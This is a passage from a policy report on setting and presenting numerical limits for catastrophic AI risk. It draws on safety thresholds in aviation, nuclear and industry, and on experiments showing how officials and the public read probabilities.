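| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Biological weapon, cyberattack or evading control | "Foreseeable" and "imminent" | Paying for the evaluators, if payment doesn't depend on the result |
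| SAFE AI proposal | "Serious" danger | Standards that the government would set | "Immediate" danger, for the emergency power | Less than under the other texts |

None of these texts contains a numerical limit on likelihood.

### Where other industries got their numbers

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour looks like a figure that someone chose for being tiny, but it came from accident records. The European aviation regulator's guidance explains the calculation. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight-hours from operational and airframe-related causes. About 10% of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours, and regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them:

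1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

The guidance states that the figure of 100 was arbitrary. But the starting point was real, and a manufacturer can check a new design against the limit. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is 114,000 years, so engineers estimate how often the whole system would fail by combining the failure rates of individual parts, taken from tests and service records.

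The method can still go wrong, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of the software in normal flight as "major" instead of "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The limit for a major failure is one in 100,000 flight-hours, 10,000 times looser than the limit for a catastrophic one. The stricter limit gave little protection because Boeing had put the failure in the wrong category. AI companies could make the same mistake, since they also classify their own risks.

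In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals based on the risks people already faced. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. Americans had about a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of dying in an accident, so the limit is about 1 in 2 million per year. A similar goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer to about 1 in 500,000 per year.

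These goals depend on what happens to people far from the reactor, which is difficult to calculate, so the commission also uses simpler targets, such as a frequency of serious damage to the reactor core below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Engineers estimate this frequency with fault trees like those in the *Reactor Safety Study*, and can check parts of the result against records of pump failures, power cuts and near misses. The goals guide the commission when it writes rules, but a plant doesn't lose its licence just because an estimate exceeds a goal.

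Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses two thresholds for an individual's risk of death. It will normally tolerate at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that an industrial plant kills any given member of the public. That was roughly the annual chance of dying on British roads when the HSE first published the limit in 1988. It considers a risk below 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable. Between the two thresholds, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

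In 2001, the HSE added a limit for large accidents. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency at a major industrial site is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The HSE based the limit on a study of the refineries and gas terminals around Canvey Island, on the Thames, and on the risk that society had been willing to tolerate there. California's SB 53 uses almost the same number of people but sets no frequency limit.

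An AI regulator's choice of which of these limits to copy matters a great deal. The four events in the example cause 1,111 expected deaths a year. Spread over the world's 8.3 billion people, that is a yearly risk to each person of about 1 in 7.5 million.

| Limit, per year | The four events | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear goal for prompt deaths: about 1 in 2 million per person | 1 in 7.5 million | Within the limit |
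| HSE's "broadly acceptable" level: 1 in a million per person | 1 in 7.5 million | Within the limit |
| HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more: 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 91 | 55 times over |

A technology with a 0.001% chance every year of killing 100 million people is acceptable under the standards for individual risk. Those standards protect the neighbours of a plant, and they work because an accident there can affect only a limited number of people. An AI catastrophe could affect everyone, so dividing the expected deaths by the world's population makes almost any risk look small. An AI regulator would need a limit on the frequency of large events, like the HSE's, and probably several limits for events of different sizes.

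### Can AI regulators copy them yet?

One argument for numerical limits is that a legislature can set one without knowing whether any model exceeds it, because whether society should accept a 0.01% chance per year of 100,000 deaths is a question about values. Companies now answer that question themselves, mostly without saying so. A limit would also show that a company needs better evidence if it can't tell whether its model's risk is below 0.01%. The Oxford memo's safety buffers would put the burden of that uncertainty on the company.

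Nuclear engineers estimated the risk of reactor disasters without waiting for a record of them. The figures in the *Reactor Safety Study* were very uncertain, but later estimates improved, partly because people had to produce estimates and critics could challenge them.

But even those engineers had far more evidence to work from than AI researchers do. Pumps fail often enough to count, and next year's pump works much like this year's. A new AI model can have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and much of the danger comes from people who look for ways around the safeguards. AI researchers also have no baseline like aviation's one accident per million hours, and no list of 100 catastrophic failures across which to divide the allowed risk.

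The tools for checking compliance are also missing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. If a legislature made a numerical limit binding now, companies would have to meet it with estimates that nobody could check, and the lowest estimate would win approval most easily.

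*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains that the law is meant to generate evidence for later rules. This is a sensible reason to begin with disclosure, but disclosures that describe risk in undefined words won't help future legislators set a numerical limit.

The objections apply much more strongly to a binding limit than to a required estimate. A regulator could ask companies for a range of yearly probabilities for incidents that kill more than 50, more than 100,000 and more than 100 million people, along with their main assumptions, without passing or failing the model on the answer. The ranges would be wide, perhaps a factor of a thousand for the largest events, and a company might still understate the risk. But officials could compare a company's range with those of other companies and an outside reviewer, and could ask for an explanation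 when the company's range changed. Hacking is the natural place for a first binding limit because the regulator could soon start checking the estimates against actual losses.

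## Do professionals judge better, and what helps them?

Most of the experiments described so far tested students or members of the public. Officials and directors, who make high-stakes decisions for a living, would be the ones reading a company's range of catastrophe probabilities. Where researchers have compared professionals with the public, the professionals did somewhat better but made the same kinds of mistake.

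No officials or executives were asked about AI risk in the experiments described here. The closest study gave national security officials uncertain, life-and-death decisions and varied only how the probabilities were stated.

### Numbers or words for national security officials

One objection to numerical probabilities is that they make guesswork look scientific, so leaders who see them may act too readily. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 officials at two military colleges. Most were US officers at about the rank of colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilians from agencies such as the State Department.

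In one scenario, a terrorist group is holding three American aid workers, and special forces have planned a rescue. Some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site and that the troops were "very likely" to get them out alive if they were there. Others read "65%" and "80%" instead of these phrases. All of them used seven-point scales to rate their support for the raid and for waiting for more information.

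Among 199 officials who read only this scenario, numbers reduced average support for the raid from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. Each change is about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. The other 208 officials also read about a drone strike and about aid to local forces, with odds ranging from favourable to unfavourable. Numbers reduced their support for the same version of the raid by 0.92 points, but the average fall across all the scenarios was only 0.10 and not statistically significant. Numbers didn't make officials keener to act, and in one scenario they made them more cautious.

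Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the caution came from better thinking or from a dislike of deciding by numbers. It may also have come from arithmetic. Officials with numbers could multiply 65% by 80% and see that the rescue had only a 52% chance of success, which nobody can work out from "likely" and "very likely". Or the numbers may have made the risk to civilians seem higher. One version of the scenario gave a 35% chance of harm to civilians and the other called it "unlikely", which people typically take to mean about 16%, according to earlier research the paper cites.

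The 208 officials also estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as that Russia's economy grew in 2014. Half answered in percentages and half chose from seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain". Friedman and colleagues scored the answers by the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, and the officials who used percentages did 14% worse. Under other scoring methods, the difference was between 6% and 17%. The percentage group gave more extreme answers, on average 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 for the group that used phrases.

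*The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) tested 1,894 national security officials. They did better than the public overall, with 98% beating random guessing, compared with 81% of people recruited online. Most of the difference in performance came from the weakest forecasters. It fell to 5% without the worst quarter and was not significant among the better half. Training may also help, since two minutes of it significantly improved the officials' performance.

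The experiment can't show whether officials can estimate tail risks. "Remote" covered everything from 0 to 14%, and the scoring grouped percentage answers into the same ranges, so an official who answered 10% got the same score as one who answered 0.001%.

### How much more is a larger effect worth?

A decision maker who compares safeguards has to notice when one does far more good than another. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested this on 191 senior staff from 22 US government agencies. The officials read about six invented programmes, such as care for people with Alzheimer's disease, including how many people each one reached, what it achieved and how long the effects lasted. For each programme, they chose the highest cost at which they would fund it, from under $1,000 to $1 billion.

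Toma and Bell measured the elasticity of these valuations, which is how strongly they rose with a programme's total effect. An elasticity of 1 would mean that officials would pay ten times as much for ten times the effect. They found an elasticity of 0.33, which means officials would pay only about twice as much.

Two aids helped. One showed two versions of the same programme, with different effects, side by side. The other was a calculator that turned each possible budget into a yearly cost per person helped. The table also includes the results that the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports for a sample of the US public. The figures in brackets show how much more people would pay for ten times the effect.

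| What people saw | Officials | US public |
|---|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 0.33 (2.1 times) | 0.21 (1.6 times) |
| Two versions side by side | 0.59 (3.9 times) | 0.46 (2.9 times) |
| Cost per person helped | 0.53 (3.4 times) | 0.38 (2.4 times) |

Officials might have good reasons not to pay in proportion to a programme's effect, for instance if they value launching a programme at all. But the calculator used only facts already on the page, so it should have made no difference if their valuations reflected only their preferences. Toma and Bell conclude that the valuations were partly due to officials finding the sums hard. Officials who felt more certain of their answers also responded more to a programme's effect. The evidence on experience is mixed. The 2022 paper found that officials who had made similar assessments at work were more sensitive to the effect, while the World Bank's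 summary says self-reported experience with evaluation made no difference.

Officials responded most to how long the effects lasted (an elasticity of 0.58) and much less to the number of people reached (0.24). Event D in the four-event example kills 1,000 times as many people as event C, but at an elasticity of 0.24, officials would treat D as only about five times as bad. C is 100 times as likely as D, so even officials who handled the probabilities perfectly would give C about 20 times as much weight as D, although D's expected loss is ten times C's. This extrapolates from social programmes to deaths, and only 13% of the officials Toma and Bell invited took part. But it suggests that senior staff can misrank tail risks for much the same reason as the public.

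### Good news, error bars and trusted advisers

Decision makers also have to change their minds when new evidence arrives. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied this with 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff who run aid programmes.

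Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw the results of further studies and then estimated again. Vivalt and Coville calculated how much weight each person gave to the new results:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (new result − old estimate)

A person with a *k* of 0 ignores the evidence, and one with a *k* of 1 adopts it completely. If *k* was 0.5, an official who expected a gain of 2 percentage points and then saw a result of 4 would then expect 3.

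People gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected. The difference in *k* was 0.17 in one analysis, but about 0.08 and not significant when Vivalt and Coville excluded anyone whose *k* fell outside 0 to 1. Participants also tended to pay too little attention to confidence intervals, though this result was noisier. In a simulation with six new studies, the two habits together would lead a typical participant to overestimate a programme's effect by about 9%. The range in which they expected the true effect to lie would be 31% too narrow.

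Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. But the biases of policymakers, researchers and people recruited online didn't differ significantly from one another. If the preference for good news carries over to AI, executives who hope to release a model will give a reassuring test result more weight than an equally strong alarming one.

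Participants did take some account of uncertainty. In another part of the study, they divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's choices would be carried out. Those who saw wide confidence intervals for cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less of the money to transfers and 5.7 points more to research. People also responded more appropriately to the precision of a result when they saw the sample size instead of the equivalent interval. In experiments involving 2,150 municipalities, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021, *How Research Affects Policy*) likewise found that Brazilian mayors valued larger studies more.

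A risk report could therefore give the number of experts or tests behind an estimate as well as its range. But that number can mislead when the sources aren't independent, as with the four AI models behind AIRO's forecasts.

The person who presents a number may matter as much as the number. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and Kc asked policymakers (156 policy professionals, according to the World Bank) to choose between programmes. The policymakers would accept a programme that raised enrolment by 5.0 percentage points less if a local expert recommended it. That is more than the 4.4-point average effect in the 36 estimates for cash transfers that Vivalt and Coville cite. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a local expert may know things that a study misses. But a board that trusts its head of safety this much may pay little attention to whether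 the written report presents the risk as a word, a grid or a curve.

### Decisions with and without a stated probability

Several weather experiments have tested whether people make better decisions when a forecast includes its uncertainty. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, concluded that they do. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes such experiments in detail. The participants were students, but they did a professional's job, deciding each night whether to salt a town's roads.

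Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted brought a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. So salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%. Some students saw only the expected temperature. Others also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100.

On average, students who saw only the temperature lost $330 a night more than they would have with the best possible decisions. The figure was $223 for those who also saw a percentage and $205 for those who saw a frequency. The percentage and frequency groups also trusted the forecasts more, and their decisions suffered less when the forecasts became less accurate. This is evidence against the fear that admitting uncertainty makes people ignore a forecast.

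The percentages did not help when the chance of freezing was low but still high enough to justify salting. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw percentages wrongly left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature.

LeClerc found a much larger effect in an experiment on a rare event, a night at 0°F (−18°C) or below. Protecting the roads cost $2,000, and leaving them unprotected on such a night cost $12,000, so the break-even point was again about 17%. One group saw the chance of such a night as a percentage. Another saw how much greater the odds were than on a typical winter night, for example "13.5 times greater". The third saw only the expected temperature. The table shows the share of each group that paid to protect the roads.

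| Chance of 0°F or below | Worth treating? | Saw a percentage | Saw odds compared with a typical night | Saw only the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 15% | 41% | 28% |
| 17% | Yes, just | 17% | 65% | 38% |
| 24% | Yes | 18% | 91% | 74% |
| 31% | Yes | 29% | 91% | 83% |

At a 31% chance, students who saw the exact probability were far less likely to protect the roads than students who saw no probability. Each group had only about 24 people, who each made this decision once, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The comparison with a typical night led many more people to act, including 41% of those who shouldn't have.

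In both these results and the hostage experiment, people who saw numbers were less willing to take the proposed step. The findings seem to conflict because holding back is cautious when the step is launching a raid, but risky when it is treating a road. If an AI company's directors respond the same way, a percentage could make them less willing to approve whichever step is proposed, whether that is releasing a system or paying for a safeguard.

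No group in LeClerc's experiment saw both the percentage and the comparison. A board would need both, because "13.5 times greater" alone could describe a rise from one in a billion to 13.5 in a billion.

### When the format fails and when the institution does

Better presentation can help only if poor presentation was the problem. A clear example is the military chiefs' advice to President Kennedy in 1961 on a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the chiefs privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but wrote that it had "a fair chance". The general who drafted the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable. Writing "30%" would have prevented the misunderstanding, though Kennedy might still have approved the invasion.

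In the Italian city of L'Aquila, an official reassured the public instead of stating the risk of an earthquake. Small tremors had shaken the area for months. A commission of scientists met there on 31 March 2009, largely because the civil protection agency wanted to calm the public. The agency's deputy head told a television reporter that the tremors were a favourable sign because they released energy, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Some survivors said that their relatives had stayed indoors that night because of the reassurance. A court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter in 2012, but an appeal court later cleared the scientists and reduced the official's sentence.

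During a swarm of tremors, the chance of a large earthquake can be a hundred times its usual level and still be below 1% a day. An accurate statement would have given both facts. In LeClerc's experiment, a low percentage on its own made people less likely to protect themselves, so "below 1%" might have reassured people nearly as much as the remark about the glass of wine. "A hundred times the usual risk" would probably have led more people to sleep outdoors. But better wording would not have made the city's old buildings safer, and the agency had no agreed plan for responding to a danger that would not materialize at least 99 times out of 100. An agency that wants to calm people also has little reason to publish the more alarming figure.

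When the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, he found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. *Challenger* broke up on the programme's 25th flight. The engineers' estimate implies a 22% chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights, and the managers' implies 0.025%.

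The flight record could not have settled the argument beforehand. Twenty-four safe flights in a row were almost certain if the managers' figure was right, but there was still a 79% chance of them if the engineers' figure was right. A report giving both estimates side by side, with the reasoning behind each, would at least have shown senior officials that their staff disagreed by a factor of 1,000.

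Poor presentation also affected the launch decision. The night before, with near-freezing temperatures forecast for the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold could stop the rubber seals from working. The discussion concentrated on past flights with damaged seals, and those flights had taken place in both warm and cool weather. When the commission later included the flights without damage, the pattern was obvious. Seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above.

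The engineers advised against launching, but their managers overruled them after NASA staff objected. A chart of all the flights might have changed some minds at that meeting, but the senior officials who made the final decision didn't know about the engineers' advice. They wouldn't have seen a better chart either, unless somebody had been obliged to pass on the dissent.

### When a company rates its own risk

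Even a perfectly informed company may accept more risk than the public would. Suppose a three-month delay would cost an AI company $1 billion and reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The delay would save society $10 billion in expected losses, ten times its cost. But if the company is worth $500 billion, its owners can't lose more than that, so the delay would save them at most $500 million in expected losses, half its cost. A clearer risk report wouldn't change this calculation, but liability insurance, a regulator or directors who care about more than the share price could.

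A company that writes its own rating can also choose among methods. Suppose the true risk is above the accepted limit, but each method has a 40% chance of putting it below. If analysts try three independent methods and report the most favourable result, the chance that they report an acceptable risk is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. This can happen without anyone lying if the analysts look harder for mistakes in the results they dislike. A company can guard against this by choosing the method before it has any results, or by publishing all three results.

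Companies have reasons to be candid too. A firm that plays down a risk can lose its staff's trust, and may break the law if its statements are misleading. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in August 2026 and declared in November that its threshold for automated research had been met, though both decisions could have brought it extra scrutiny.

Outside reviewers help less if the company chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues showed this in a two-year experiment, published in 2013, with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors hired by the factories they inspected tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories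 they inspected cut their pollution.

A regulator could assign and pay AI evaluators in the same way. Checking their work would be harder, because an inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions but can't measure the probability of a catastrophe. Random checks would work better for the inputs to an estimate, such as a model's test scores or how often its safeguards fail.

### The evidence for each remedy

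Side-by-side presentation has the best support, because Toma and Bell found that it raised officials' sensitivity by nearly 80%, compared with 60% for their calculator. When they gave members of the public both aids, the improvement was roughly twice as large as with one. The equivalent for AI is a table of safeguards showing the cost per expected death prevented. If one safeguard halves the chance of event A, another halves the chance of event D, and each costs $10 million a year, the table would show $20 million for the first and $20,000 for the second.

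This remedy still needs to be tested on tail risks. Each of Toma and Bell's pairs consisted of two versions of one programme, which are easier to compare than a cyberattack and a pandemic. A single cost figure also doesn't show how uncertain the underlying probability is. If the estimate for D is 1,000 times too high, the second safeguard costs as much per death prevented as the first.

There is less evidence for action rules agreed beforehand, and it is mixed. In some of LeClerc's experiments, students got computer advice to salt the roads whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more. The advice was the best possible, but students who saw it without the probability did no better overall than those who saw only the temperature. Explaining the mathematics or the long-run benefit didn't significantly improve their overall results. Students who saw both did better overall, but they still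 ignored the advice more than half the time when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%.

False alarms are one reason people ignore a good rule. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) also studied them in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. LeClerc's dissertation reports that fewer false alarms led to better decisions up to a point, but that including the probability did more to make people follow the advice. Almost all alarms about AI catastrophes would be false. If a company delays a release whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 10,000, 9,999 out of 10,000 delays at that threshold will seem unnecessary afterwards. Directors who can override the rule will probably start to do so.

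These students, however, were following somebody else's advice. A board that sets its own rule and needs outside consent to break it might behave differently, and the weather experiments didn't test that. The experiments suggest that a report should state the break-even probability. Of 226 students who had no aid, only two said they had worked it out from the costs. Those who described using a cutoff for the chance of freezing set it at around 30% on average, nearly twice the correct figure.

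Comparisons with familiar risks have helped members of the public tell small probabilities apart, but none of the experiments on professionals described here tested such comparisons. LeClerc's comparison with a typical night suggests that they can also cause overreaction. A presenter would do best to compare the risk with several others, some more likely and some less, so that how alarming it looks doesn't depend on a single comparison.

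Frequencies did about as well as percentages in the road-salting experiment, with no statistically reliable difference. The chances in that experiment ranged from 10% to 51%, and in that range "25%" and "25 out of 100" are equally easy to read. A fixed denominator should matter more when a table contains both 0.1% and 0.001%. The research supporting a fixed denominator was done with lay people, but using one takes no extra effort and is unlikely to do harm.

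Simulated experience, in which people watch outcomes occur at their true rate, has the weakest support for tail risks. In Tyszka and Sawicki's studies, sequences of photographs helped people distinguish between probabilities in one experiment but not in the other. LeClerc suspects that living through many nights without frost taught students to take too many risks. This problem would be worse for Event D, which happens about once in 100,000 simulated years. At ten years a second, a director would have to watch for nearly three hours to see it once on average, and would see nothing happen for almost all of that time. Rehearsing the disaster would avoid this problem and could reveal gaps in a company's plans, but it would give the directors no sense of how unlikely the disaster is.
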